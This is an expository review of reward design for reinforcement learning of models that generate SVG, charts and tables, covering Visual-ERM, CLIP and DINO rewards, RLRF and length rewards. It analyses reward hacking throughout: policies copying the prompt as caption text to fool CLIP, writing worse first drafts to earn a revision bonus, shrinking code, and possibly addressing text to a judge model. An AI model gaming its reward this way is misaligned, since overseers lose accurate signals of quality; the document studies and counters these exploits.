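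Liu and colleagues use the table to argue that a reward must examine the rendered image, but the wrong numbers also appear in the markup. TEDS counts these errors but averages them with the correct cells, so the example shows a weighting problem at least as much as a lack of visual information. The case against comparing code is stronger for SVG, because very different files can produce the same picture.

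Their alternative is Visual-ERM, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that looks at the target and the rendered output and writes a list of differences. They built its training data in four steps:

1. They collected charts, tables and SVG graphics together with the correct code.
2. They produced flawed versions in two ways. Large models inserted errors of chosen types into the correct code, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, attempted the task and made its own mistakes.
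3. They rendered each flawed version and paired it with the original image.
4. GPT-5-mini listed the differences in each pair, giving each a category, a location, a description and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (critical). Filters then removed entries that contradicted the rendered image or the correct code.

The resulting 104,000 chart pairs, 125,000 table pairs and 111,000 SVG pairs were used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B. The inserted errors cover types of mistake that the small model might rarely make, and that model's own attempts resemble what a policy produces during training.

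A drawing's reward is 1 minus the ratio of its total severity to the largest total in the batch for the same task. Three drawings with totals of 2, 5 and 10 get 0.8, 0.5 and 0 if 10 is the largest total. If another drawing in the batch has a total of 40, the same three get 0.95, 0.875 and 0.75. One terrible drawing can therefore shrink the reward differences among the others. If the optimiser divides by the group's standard deviation, it restores those differences in groups where every rollout renders.

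Summing severities may also favour sparse drawings. If the model describes a blank page as one critical error, "the drawing is missing", the total is 3, whereas a full drawing with five minor flaws totals 5. Liu and colleagues don't report such a case, and the outcome depends on how many separate errors the model lists for the missing content. Scoring a few blank pages before training would show whether this happens. A smaller flaw is that their printed SVG prompt asks for severities but requires an output format with no field for them.

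Visual-ERM's error lists have an average F1 score of 42.1 under strict matching on its own benchmark of 1,335 image pairs. F1 combines the share of listed errors that are real with the share of real errors that are listed. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scores 5.3, the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B 29.5 and Gemini-3-Flash 40.6. On SVG alone, Visual-ERM scores only 28.3, and its severity totals correlate with the reference totals at 0.60. A policy trained for a long time against this judge could learn to produce errors that it misses.

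The benchmark is less independent of GPT-5-mini than it should be. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-5-mini "plays no role at evaluation time", yet they name it as one of the three models that drafted the benchmark's annotations. Their headline scores also equal those in the comparison where GPT-5-mini decides which listed errors match. Changing the matching model moves the average F1 only between 40.8 and 43.0, so that choice matters little. GPT-5-mini's role in the annotation could matter more, because Visual-ERM also learned from GPT-5-mini what counts as an error.

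In a separate test that didn't rely on the annotations, Liu and colleagues gave Visual-ERM's lists to an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and let it revise its charts over three rounds. Its average score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, whereas revising from its own criticism lowered the score to 65.7. This suggests that the lists contain usable information for charts. In a similar test on SVG, the score rose only from 64.2 to 65.2, which may be because the lists were weaker or because the model couldn't act on them.

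### Whether the DINO reward was hacked

Liu and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO on different rewards. The table gives average benchmark scores, where higher is better. VinciCoder is a model already fine-tuned for visual coding tasks.

| Task and starting model | Before | DINO reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | – | 78.0 |
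| Charts, VinciCoder | 67.4 | 72.5 | – | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| SVG, VinciCoder | 87.9 | 86.3 | – | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM gives the best result in every row. Its reward includes a bonus for code that renders, but the bonus explains little of the gain, since the average on tables is still 79.0 without it. A training step took 0.17 hours with Visual-ERM and 0.24 hours with the much smaller DINO network. The DINO reward is slower because it cuts each image into patches and scores them separately, so the comparison used a fairly careful form of DINO similarity rather than one vector per image.

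The explanation for these results is less well supported than the results. Liu and colleagues report that the text-based and DINO rewards rose quickly during training and then levelled off, which they call consistent with reward hacking. But a bounded reward also levels off when it nears its maximum, when the policy reaches the limit of its ability, or when the rollouts become too similar to produce advantages. Evidence of hacking would require a second measure of quality that stays flat or falls while the reward rises.

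The reward curves come from chart training, where the second measure rose. The DINO-trained policy improved from 69.6 to 76.1, more than three quarters of the gain that Visual-ERM achieved. Most of that improvement came from more scripts running, with the share that executed rising from 82.2% to 90.8% in one of the benchmark's two settings and from 86.8% to 91.7% in the other. If failed scripts count as zero, the average score per working script rose only from about 82.4 to 83.5, compared with 84.8 for Visual-ERM. The DINO reward was not hacked on charts, but it was weak, adding little to the quality of working charts, as its insensitivity to detail would predict.

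On tables, by contrast, the DINO-trained policy fell 11.5 points below its starting model. That meets one of the two conditions in Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. The other condition is that DINO similarity tracked table quality in the starting model's outputs, which nobody measured. Because a table is mostly small text, DINO may never have distinguished good tables from bad ones, in which case the reward was the wrong objective.

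Using TEDS as the reward for tables comes closer to a documented hack in the looser sense. The training reward rose steadily, but TEDS on the two test sets hardly changed (from 78.9 to 79.2 and from 72.7 to 73.0). Edit distance, where lower is better, worsened from 23.2 to 31.6 and from 26.9 to 35.3. Overfitting to the training tables could explain the flat TEDS scores, but it explains the worse edit distance less easily. A third benchmark improved from 75.3 to 78.6, so performance didn't worsen everywhere.

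For SVG, the decline under DINO is small and not uniform across measures. CLIP similarity rose slightly from 92.5 to 92.7, while SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9 and LPIPS distance, where lower is better, rose from 19.2 to 23.3. Training that improves overall resemblance at the expense of local accuracy would produce this pattern. The run started from a strong model. An embedding reward probably helps a weak model more, because a weak model's drawings still differ from the target in ways that the features capture.

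### Reading the elements from the code

Charts can also be scored by recording the elements that the plotting program draws. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce charts in Python with the plotting library Matplotlib. Their scoring code wraps Matplotlib's functions so that, for example, every call to draw text first records the text. They run the generated and reference scripts this way, then compare chart type and text by F1, colours by their distance in a colour space modelled on human vision, and layout by the number of rows and columns. The rule-based reward is the average of the four scores.

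This reward detects the wrong axis label that an embedding may miss. But a chart whose labels overlap unreadably can still get the full reward of 1, because every string is present. The data values aren't among the four elements, so bars of the wrong height don't lower the reward as long as the labels, colours and chart type match. Tang and colleagues name overlapping elements, inaccurate data points and badly sized fonts as the risks of training on rules alone. Matplotlib's text-drawing call also receives each label's position and font, so a stricter version could compute the labels' bounding boxes and test them for overlap, as GeoSVG-RL does with boxes from a browser.

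Their own remedy is to add a judge. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares the two images and awards up to 100 points for type, layout, text, data, style and clarity. These are the single-turn results on ChartMimic, a chart benchmark, with a weight of 0.1 on correct response format throughout:

| Weight on rules | Weight on judge | Element score | Visual score by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
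| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0.0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

The element score is the same metric as the rule-based reward, so a high value in the first row doesn't show that the charts are good. The visual score is better evidence because a different model assigns it, although its criteria resemble those of the training judge. Moving a weight of only 0.1 from the rules to the judge raised the visual score by 5.1 points and lowered the element score by half a point. Using the judge alone lowered the element score by about six points, which suggests that even a 72-billion-parameter model misses wrong labels and colours that a simple comparison catches.

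Tang and colleagues also found an exploit unrelated to the image comparison. Their model writes a chart, receives the rendered result and writes a second version. To encourage useful revisions, they tried a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second version scored higher than the first. This meant a worse first draft could increase the total reward. If both versions score 0.84, the total is 0.84, but if the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.84, the total is 0.94.

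The policy learned to do this. Only 64.5% of its first drafts ran, compared with 91.8% in a run without the bonus, and their element score was 66.7 compared with 81.8. The final versions from the two runs scored nearly the same, at 84.3 and 83.9. Because 87.5% of the charts got better on revision, the result would have looked excellent to anyone tracking only the improvement between drafts.

Adding half of the first draft's score to the reward restored the quality of the first drafts, but the model then repeated its code unchanged in 55.6% of cases. Separating drafting from revising worked. In the first stage, all rollouts in a group revise the same first draft, and the update applies only to the revisions, so the model gains nothing by writing a worse draft. The second stage trains both versions together and rewards only the final one. The final element score was 86.0, and charts that already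 ran improved by 0.55 points on average.

Wrapping functions works for Matplotlib because most charts pass through a small set of calls. Zheng and colleagues want one reward for charts, SVG and web pages, so their system, UniCoder, has a small language model read the code instead. The extractor, Qwen2.5-3B, lists the attributes it finds in the generated code and in the reference code. The attribute reward is

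$$R_{\text{attr}} = \frac{\text{number of generated attributes that also occur in the reference}}{\text{number of attributes in the reference}}$$

The total reward adds a term for code that runs and the CLIP similarity between the two images.

The formula measures recall, so it doesn't penalize superfluous labels. If the reference has four attributes and a rollout contains those four plus 30 unwanted labels, the reward is still 1. An F1 score, like the one Tang and colleagues use for text, would be 0.21. If the code doesn't remove duplicates from the extractor's lists, a repeated correct label would count several times and could push the reward above 1.

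The choice of attributes matters even more for SVG. Zheng and colleagues give coordinates and axis limits as examples, but their printed extractor prompt covers only text and colours. For a black icon without text, the reference list then holds a single colour, so any black shape gets the full attribute reward and only the CLIP term compares shapes. The extractor also never receives the image, so although the prompt specifies visible text, the extractor might still list a label that is hidden behind another shape or appears only in a comment.

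Despite these gaps, removing the attribute reward lowered scores on three benchmarks. The score on UniSVG, an SVG benchmark, fell from 82.3 to 76.2, and the element score on ChartMimic fell from 76.1 to 70.4. On a web-page benchmark, colour accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.870 and position accuracy from 0.925 to 0.875. The drop in position accuracy is surprising if the extractor reads only text and colours. The benchmark may pair blocks by their text before comparing their positions, or the prompt used in training may have covered more than the printed one.

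Even without the attribute reward, UniCoder's SVG score was above its starting value of 70.7, so CLIP similarity may have improved a weak model, although DINO similarity did nothing for a strong one. Part of the gain may also have come from UniCoder's use of reference code. When no rollout in a group scores above a threshold, the system replaces the worst one with the reference code, so the policy can learn from a correct answer that it didn't produce.

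## Scoring a rendered image against a text prompt

### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

A text-to-SVG prompt has no target image, so the reward has to compare the rendered image with the prompt itself. The usual tool is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a vector in the same space. The cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how closely the image matches the text.

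OpenAI trained the two networks together on image–caption pairs from the web. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

where $v_i$ is the image's vector and $t_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both of length 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. A second term does the same for each caption across the images. The loss falls when an image fits its own caption better than the other captions in the batch.

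Any feature that singles out the right caption lowers this loss, including lettering in the image. Book covers, shop signs and packaging often show words that their captions repeat, so recognising the words is an efficient way to find the match. The vector for a picture of a word therefore tends to lie close to the text vector for that word. In 2021, OpenAI researchers demonstrated this by sticking a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, which CLIP then classified as an iPod.

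*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* uses this kind of similarity as its main reward. It rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the result by a validity gate:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(t, v) + 1\big)$$

The gate $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format and renders in CairoSVG, and 0 otherwise. (When a reference image exists, a similar term based on DINO can join the sum inside the gate.)

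The rescaling gives almost any image that renders more than half the maximum reward, which brings back the blank-page problem that multiplication was supposed to solve. In the paper's tests, average CLIP cosines run from 0.184 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to 0.284 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model by this measure, and rescaling turns these into 0.592 and 0.642. Suppose two of four rollouts fail, one is a blank page with a cosine of 0.15, and one is a good drawing with a cosine of 0.28. The blank page then has an advantage of +0.27, close to the good drawing's +0.34. A designer could avoid this by subtracting a blank page's score for the same prompt and setting negative results to zero.

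### A caption in place of a drawing

In RLRF's text-to-SVG training, the policy learned to exploit CLIP's sensitivity to lettering. For the prompt "a dog riding a red bicycle", the exploit needs only a file like this:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 400 400">
  <text x="20" y="200" font-size="24">a dog riding a red bicycle</text>
</svg>
```

The file draws neither a dog nor a bicycle. The example is invented, but it uses the trick that Rodriguez and colleagues describe. They report that the trick raises CLIP-based rewards in particular, and they call it common but don't say how often it occurred.

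A policy can easily learn to raise its score by writing the prompt as text in the image. The prompt is already in its input, and copying a short sentence takes only a few tokens, whereas drawing a recognisable dog on a bicycle takes many shapes with coordinates that fit together. The file also passes any check that tests only whether the code renders.

The tiny-viewBox exploit depended on a bug in the scoring code, and fixing the bug stopped the exploit. Here the renderer and CLIP both work as designed, so a fix has to forbid or ignore something that SVG allows.

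### Stripping the text or rejecting the file

Rodriguez and colleagues remove any text from the SVG before rendering it, so a caption adds nothing to the score. *Symbolic Graphics Programming* instead rejects the whole file, setting the gate to zero, if its parser finds `<text>`, `<tspan>` or `<textPath>`, the three SVG elements that draw text.

The table compares the two rules on four rollouts for one prompt, using invented rewards. It lists each rollout's reward, followed by its advantage.

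| Rollout | No repair | Text stripped | File rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drawing | 0.6 (−0.05) | 0.6 (+0.20) | 0.6 (+0.375) |
| Rough drawing | 0.3 (−0.35) | 0.3 (−0.10) | 0.3 (+0.075) |
| Caption alone | 0.8 (+0.15) | 0.1 (−0.30) | 0 (−0.225) |
| Good drawing with caption | 0.9 (+0.25) | 0.6 (+0.20) | 0 (−0.225) |

If the text isn't stripped before scoring, the update reinforces both rollouts that contain the caption and discourages the good drawing that doesn't. Stripping turns the caption-only file into a blank page, which gets the lowest advantage, but the good drawing scores the same with or without a caption. Because GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all its tokens, the update makes the caption more probable along with the drawing. The policy can therefore keep writing captions that don't affect the reward but appear when a user opens the file. Whoever deploys such a model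 should also strip the text from its outputs, or at least count how many contain it.

Rejection discourages the caption in both files, but it also discourages the good drawing around the caption and reinforces the rough drawing simply for containing no text. It can also leave the policy without a signal if every rollout for a prompt contains a text element.

Neither paper compares its repair with the other's or with no repair, so the choice has to be made without test results. Rejection seems better for pictures that never need words, because the user then gets the same image that was scored. If the policy still writes text in most of its rollouts, though, rejection would discard most of them, so a run could begin with stripping and switch to rejection later.

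Rodriguez and colleagues write that they remove `<text>` elements "or related primitives that visually encode the input prompt". If their filter removes only text that matches the prompt, the policy could write "dog" and "bike" as separate labels and still keep much of the increase in score. A list of forbidden elements can also miss some, such as SVG's `<foreignObject>`, which can display ordinary HTML text in a browser. A list of permitted drawing elements is safer because it excludes any element the designer didn't think of.

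### Pictures that need words

Both repairs are reasonable only for drawings that don't need text, such as a dog on a bicycle. A logo often consists of a name. The diagrams that GeoSVG-RL generates would be useless without labels, but under the rejection rule a correct diagram with labels scores zero.

*Symbolic Graphics Programming* avoids most of the conflict through its choice of data. Half of its 95,026 training examples are photograph captions and half are descriptions of vector illustrations, excluding illustrations about letters, Chinese characters or text. For the single-object part of its benchmark, it removed every file that contains text elements and every prompt with words such as "logo", "label", "sign" or "number", so the results on that part don't measure how the ban affects requests for logos. Another part of the benchmark uses a list of 80 common objects that includes a stop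 sign, and a model that obeys the ban must leave the sign blank or build the word from shapes.

For prompts that do ask for words, a designer could score the lettering and the drawing separately. The reward code would take the requested string from the prompt, check that a visible text element contains exactly that string, and strip all text before computing the CLIP score. A bakery logo would get credit for the name and the picture of bread, but adding the word "bread" would not raise its score. None of the work covered here tests this combination.

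Building words from shapes is also a way around both repairs. This path draws a capital T without any text element:

```
<path d="M 10 10 H 50 V 20 H 35 V 60 H 25 V 20 H 10 Z"/>
```

A policy could also draw words with path commands such as `H` and `V`, which make horizontal and vertical lines. CLIP receives only pixels, so a word drawn this way could raise the score as much as a word in a text element. Neither RLRF nor *Symbolic Graphics Programming* reports a policy that did this. It would be harder to learn than copying the prompt into a text element, which raises the score immediately, because a path has to resemble a letter before it helps and a whole caption needs about twenty letters. A policy might still learn to draw one short word, since letters like T, L and H need only a few rectangles. Running text recognition on the rendered images and comparing the result with the prompts would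 catch copied words, whichever elements the policy used.

### What the similarity score rewards once text is gone

With text banned, the similarity reward in *Symbolic Graphics Programming* worked well. After 750 steps of GRPO, the 7B model's score for combining objects, attributes and positions rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a second measure, in which a vision-language model answers questions about each picture, the share of correct answers rose from 0.325 to 0.596. Neither measure was part of the reward, so the improvement is probably real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still scores much higher on the first measure, at 84.8, but slightly lower on the second, at 0.584.

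The choice of encoder affected the result, since these runs differ only in the network that compares text and image. SigLIP is a later variant of CLIP that is trained to score each image–caption pair separately instead of against the rest of the batch.

| Encoder in the reward | Correct answers about photograph captions | Correct answers about single objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
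| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.575 | 0.567 |
| SigLIP Base | 0.632 | 0.560 |
| SigLIP Large | 0.628 | 0.549 |

SigLIP's lead comes entirely from the photograph captions, which describe fuller scenes. The larger SigLIP did no better than the smaller one, so a bigger encoder does not necessarily make a better reward.

The choice of encoder also affected the style. The policy tended to fill shapes with named colours such as `red` and `royalblue` under CLIP and with muted shades such as `#A0AAAA` under SigLIP, though no prompt specified either palette. This is harmless here, but it shows that a policy learns an encoder's stylistic biases as well as what things look like.

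Counting is a more serious weakness. The benchmark prompts specify numbers of objects, such as three apples and four bananas. The model's counting score reached 60.0 at step 360, then gradually fell to 51.4 by step 780. Meanwhile, the similarity score kept improving and was higher at steps 630 and 900 than at step 300. This could be the start of reward hacking, although overall performance held roughly steady.

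One explanation for the counting errors is that cosine similarity rewards anything people associate with the prompt. As training went on, the policy added more unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake or waves and a surfer at a beach, and often marked them "optional" in the code's comments. These details improve many scenes, but they can also make a count wrong, and cosine similarity may barely change between five apples and six. Comparing the counting errors with the number of unrequested objects would test this explanation.

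### Asking a vision-language model

Rodriguez and colleagues found CLIP a weak training signal for SVG. They attribute this to CLIP's training on natural images, whereas the policy's drawings consist of rectangles, spirals and curves in an abstract style. They used a vision-language model as the judge instead, as ReLook does for web pages.

The evidence against CLIP is weaker than this explanation suggests. Rodriguez and colleagues publish no scores for a policy trained on CLIP alone, and in *Symbolic Graphics Programming* even the weakest CLIP encoder raised the average share of correct answers from 0.325 to 0.545. The two projects used different base models and prompts. The caption exploit may also have made CLIP look worse in RLRF than it would have if text had been removed from the start.

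RLRF's judge receives one of two prompts. The easy one is "Does the drawing resemble the description", followed by the text prompt. With the hard one, the judge must decide whether the image matches the description "clearly, accurately, and aesthetically pleasing". Both call for a yes or no answer. Rodriguez and colleagues don't explain how they turn that answer into a number. They could count yes as 1 and no as 0, or use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes".

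When the reward is either one or zero, the difficulty of the question matters a great deal. RLRF samples 16 rollouts per caption in this setting. If each rollout has a 5% chance of a yes, all 16 get a no in 44% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The same happens at a 95% chance, where all 16 get a yes in 44% of groups. An easy question is therefore useful early in training and a hard one later. Using the probability of a yes as the reward avoids most of these ties, because two drawings that both get a yes can still score differently, such as 0.71 and 0.88.

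Using a judge doesn't by itself solve the caption problem, because vision-language models can read. A picture that shows only the words "a dog riding a red bicycle" might get a yes to the easy question. A policy could also learn to write text addressed to the judge, such as a claim that the drawing is accurate, though none of the sources here reports this. Removing text elements before scoring blocks both tricks unless the policy draws the letters as shapes.

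The paper does not make clear which model judged the images during training. One appendix names Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chosen because it uses little memory during training, and another passage describes it as the only source of reward. But the appendix on reward hacking says the final reward mix also included an evaluator based on Qwen2.5-72B, which was meant to reduce the reward from the caption trick. The difference affects how far the test results can be trusted, because the test judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

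The policy in this experiment was Qwen3-8B, a language model without an image encoder. It trained for 1,000 steps on captions alone, with no example SVG files. These are the results on captions from Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs:

| Model | CLIP score | Judge's score for matching the prompt (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 22.50 | 2.74 |
| After RLRF on Flickr30k captions | 24.42 | 3.65 |
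| After RLRF on icon captions | 22.64 | 3.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.40 | 3.37 |

On the judge's scale, 3 means the main objects match but notable details differ, and 4 means only small discrepancies remain. The gain from 2.74 to 3.65 is large, but the training and test judges come from the same model family. They probably make some of the same errors, and a policy that learned to exploit the 7B judge's errors would also score well with the 72B judge. If the 72B evaluator in the reward mix was the same model as the test judge, the test partly repeats the training reward.

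The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also suggests some caution, because the trained model beats Claude according to the Qwen judge but trails it by three points on CLIP. Either CLIP underrates the trained model's style, as Rodriguez and colleagues would argue, or the judge overrates the kind of image that a smaller Qwen model rewarded during training. Scores from people, or from a judge outside the Qwen family, would show which explanation is right.

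The model's CLIP score rose by almost two points on Flickr30k, which is some independent evidence of improvement if CLIP wasn't part of the final reward. On a benchmark of illustrations, however, its judge score rose from 3.63 to 3.95 while its CLIP score only rose from 29.05 to 29.06. Stripping text doesn't teach the policy to stop writing it, so captions could also have inflated the CLIP scores if the test images kept their text.

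### Legibility and human preference in pixel images

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded FLUX.1, a model that generates pixels, for producing readable text instead of banning it. The prompts asked for images containing particular words, such as a highway billboard about a gas station, and the reward was how accurately a text-recognition program read those words in the image. As a baseline, they trained FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such models.

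As the text-recognition score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 and then to 0.95, the lettering grew until it crowded out the rest of the picture. In one case, a map became a giant banner with no map elements. The text-recognition program was poor at reading slanted text that people could read easily, so the policy raised its reward by making the words bigger and straighter.

Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to pick the best image from four models, including the untrained generator. On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were for a tie among the three trained models, so people noticed little improvement when the score rose from 0.87 to 0.95. On overall quality, the untrained generator received 33% of the votes, the baseline that scored 0.87 received 18%, and the baseline that scored 0.95 received 8%.

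Wang and colleagues trained the remaining model with their own method, GDRO, which learns from groups of images generated in advance and includes a term that keeps the model likely to produce the best image in each group. The model reached a recognition score of 0.87 and won 34% of the quality votes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GDRO doesn't fully prevent reward hacking.

SVG would make this exploit even easier, since a policy can enlarge its lettering by changing one `font-size` value. But SVG also allows a better reward, because the requested string can be read directly from the code. A check for the correct string and an acceptable size gives no extra credit for larger letters and doesn't penalise slanted ones.

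Rewards learned from human choices have their own biases. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people would prefer, as the reward. Training with Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, but human evaluators rated the image quality below that of the original model. When the reward was text recognition, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but ratings of both aesthetics and quality fell.

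Adv-GRPO counters reward hacking by updating the reward model during training. For each prompt, a stronger model generates eight reference images. When the policy's images score higher on average than the references, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of hacking and trains the reward model to tell the two sets apart, so that features typical of the hacked images receive less reward. PickScore ended at 22.78, almost as high as before, and evaluators preferred the quality of the new images in 70% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO. The PickScore-trained model still produced lower-quality images than the untrained generator, so some of the bias remained.

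Text recognition follows fixed rules, so it can't be retrained in this way. Mao and colleagues add CLIP similarity to a reference image to that reward, so the score also reflects the rest of the picture. Accuracy stayed at 0.91, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of their images to those of Flow-GRPO's in 85% of comparisons.

They also replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINO's features, trained to separate references from generated images. The resulting model beat the untrained generator on aesthetics, quality and match with the prompt. It also beat a model trained on plain DINO similarity, winning 75% of the comparisons on aesthetics. The classifier keeps learning from the policy's latest images, while a fixed similarity measure has the same flaws for the whole run.

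Applying this to SVG would require rendered vector drawings as references. If the references were photographs, the classifier could distinguish them from the policy's drawings by texture alone, and the policy would learn little about whether it had drawn the right thing.

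## Rewarding short or simple code

A reward computed from the picture alone can't separate two files that render the same. Both of these elements draw a gold sun, and the difference between the results is too small to see:

```
<circle cx="75" cy="25" r="12" fill="gold"/>
<path d="M87 25C87 31.6 81.6 37 75 37S63 31.6 63 25 68.4 13 75 13 87 18.4 87 25Z" fill="gold"/>
```

A length reward is a term that depends on how many tokens the code has. There are two reasons to use one. Fine-tuned models often fail to end their output at the right point, and compact code is usually easier to edit. For example, to enlarge the sun, a person changes one number in the circle version but most of the numbers in the path version, which is also about twice as long.

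### Bloated files and endless ones

Automatic tracing programs are accurate but produce long code. On the SVG-Stack-Hard test set, Rodriguez and colleagues measured a pixel error of 4.25 for one such program, VTracer, and 4.01 for their own 7B model. VTracer's files were on average 12,900 tokens longer than the reference files, while the model's were 248 tokens longer. LIVE, which optimises the shapes separately for each picture, reached an error of 2.22, but its files were 18,300 tokens longer than the reference files and each picture took about 20 minutes. Someone who only wants an accurate copy doesn't need a language model, so much of the reason to train one is to get shorter or simpler code.

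Loops may account for much of the fine-tuned 7B model's surplus of about 2,800 tokens, because a looping rollout repeats drawing commands until it reaches the token limit. If generation stops at 32,000 tokens, loops in 9% of files would account for the whole average surplus, even if the other 91% matched their references' lengths exactly. It is therefore useful to report the median length and the share of files that hit the limit, as well as the mean, when measuring bloat. Loops also slow down training because each one must finish before the reward code can score it, and RLRF caps the output length partly for this reason.

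Length is only a proxy for editability. A designer who opens a file benefits from group tags, element names and comments, which add tokens without changing the picture. A strong reward for short code would also favour merging twenty shapes of one colour into a single path, which removes nineteen copies of the colour attribute but leaves the designer unable to select one shape and move it.

### The length reward in RLRF

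With $L_{\text{pred}}$ for the number of tokens in the generated file and $L_{\text{gt}}$ for the number in the reference, Rodriguez and colleagues define the reward as

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{L_{\text{gt}}}\,\max\Big(0,\; L_{\text{pred}} - \frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

and then clip it to the range from −1 to 1. For a reference of 1,000 tokens this gives:

| Tokens in the generated file | Length reward |
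|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1 (−1.25 before clipping) |
| 1,500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.94 |
| 500 or fewer | 1 |

A correct copy of the reference file scores 0.75, less than a file half as long. Aiming below the reference length makes some sense, since the references come from GitHub and many probably contain redundant code. But the formula applies the same target to every file. A reference that draws its sun as a path can be shortened by using a circle instead, but one that already uses a circle for the sun and a single path for the hill can only be shortened by removing parts of the picture.

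For long outputs, the clip takes effect at about 1,914 tokens. A 2,000-token file and a 30,000-token loop both score −1, so this term does not favor the milder failure.

### How the length collapsed

Rodriguez and colleagues blame this reward for the runs where files kept shrinking until the output was unusable. They write that lengths below half the reference "still receive increasingly higher rewards", with a peak of 1 at exactly half.

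Those two statements contradict each other, and the printed formula doesn't support the first. Below half the reference length, the maximum in the formula is zero, so further shortening doesn't change the score. With a 1,000-token reference, for example, files of 499 and 50 tokens both score 1. The term explains why the policy cuts its files in half, but the paper doesn't explain why the policy kept cutting. The training code may have differed from the printed formula.

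The printed formula can still push the average length somewhat below half, because a policy samples a range of lengths. Suppose the lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 200. Half the files are longer than 500 tokens and lose a little reward, so the expected reward is 0.980. Lowering the mean to 300 tokens raises it to 0.997. That gain of 0.017 could make the policy drift toward shorter files, but the incentive shrinks as the mean falls and seems too weak to ruin a model by itself.

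Other parts of the reward can favour short files even when they don't measure length. Each additional element can introduce a fatal syntax error. If each 100 tokens carry a 3% risk of one, a file of 1,000 tokens renders 74% of the time and a file of 500 tokens 86% of the time. Squared pixel error also favours short files, because it penalises a missing stroke less than a misplaced one. Once all the rollouts in a group are too short to resemble the target, they differ little in image reward. To test whether the length term is still making files shorter, one could set its weight to zero as soon as the average length falls below half the reference length. If the files kept shrinking, something else would be the cause.

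### The price of a detail

The policy doesn't need a flaw in the image score to profit from cutting code. Suppose one rollout reproduces the target faithfully, with an image reward of 0.90 and the full 1,000 tokens, and another draws it more crudely, with an image reward of 0.75 and 500 tokens. The total is the image reward plus the length reward times its weight:

| Weight on length | Faithful drawing | Cruder drawing |
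|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.85 |

When the length reward has a weight of 1, the cruder drawing gets the higher total reward, and if these were the only two rollouts, its advantage would be +0.05. At a weight of 0.1, the faithful drawing scores clearly higher, and at 0.6 the two tie. In general, halving a file of reference length adds 0.25 to the length reward, so the total reward rises whenever the cut lowers the image reward by less than a quarter of the weight.

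A smaller cut, from 1,000 tokens to 900, also raises the length reward, from 0.75 to 0.84. At a weight of 1, a detail that takes those 100 tokens must therefore add more than 0.09 to the image reward to raise the total reward. Few small details add that much, because something like a cat's eyes covers only a handful of pixels. At a weight of 0.1, the same detail needs to add only 0.009.

Removing a shape that another shape covers completely doesn't change the image reward, so it raises the total reward at any positive weight on short code. This is the best argument for a small weight, which can remove hidden shapes while keeping visible details such as a cat's eyes.

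### Two repairs for the collapse

Rodriguez and colleagues first tried a fixed reward of −1 for any file shorter than half the reference length. The reward therefore drops sharply just below the length that earns the most. With the 1,000-token reference, a 500-token file scores 1 and a 499-token file scores −1.

A model can't hit an exact token count, so it has to keep some distance from the edge. If its lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the expected length reward is highest at an average of about 740 tokens. With a standard deviation of 50, the best average is about 640. These calculations assume normally distributed lengths and ignore the image reward. The repair sets a floor, but the policy still earns more for dropping a quarter or a third of the code than for matching the reference.

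The fixed penalty also penalizes a good compact file as much as an endless loop. If a reference uses 1,000 tokens for circles written as paths, a rollout that draws the same picture with 400 tokens of `circle` elements scores −1 on length. Two nearly identical rollouts on either side of the cutoff differ by 2 points, as much as the entire range of the image reward. A gap that large over a token or two could easily make training erratic.

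The fix that Rodriguez and colleagues found more stable keeps the formula unchanged. They start the length reward at a weight of 0.1, at which halving a file earns only 0.025, and increase the weight gradually during training. They say that after enough reinforcement learning, the model is no longer biased towards overly short files.

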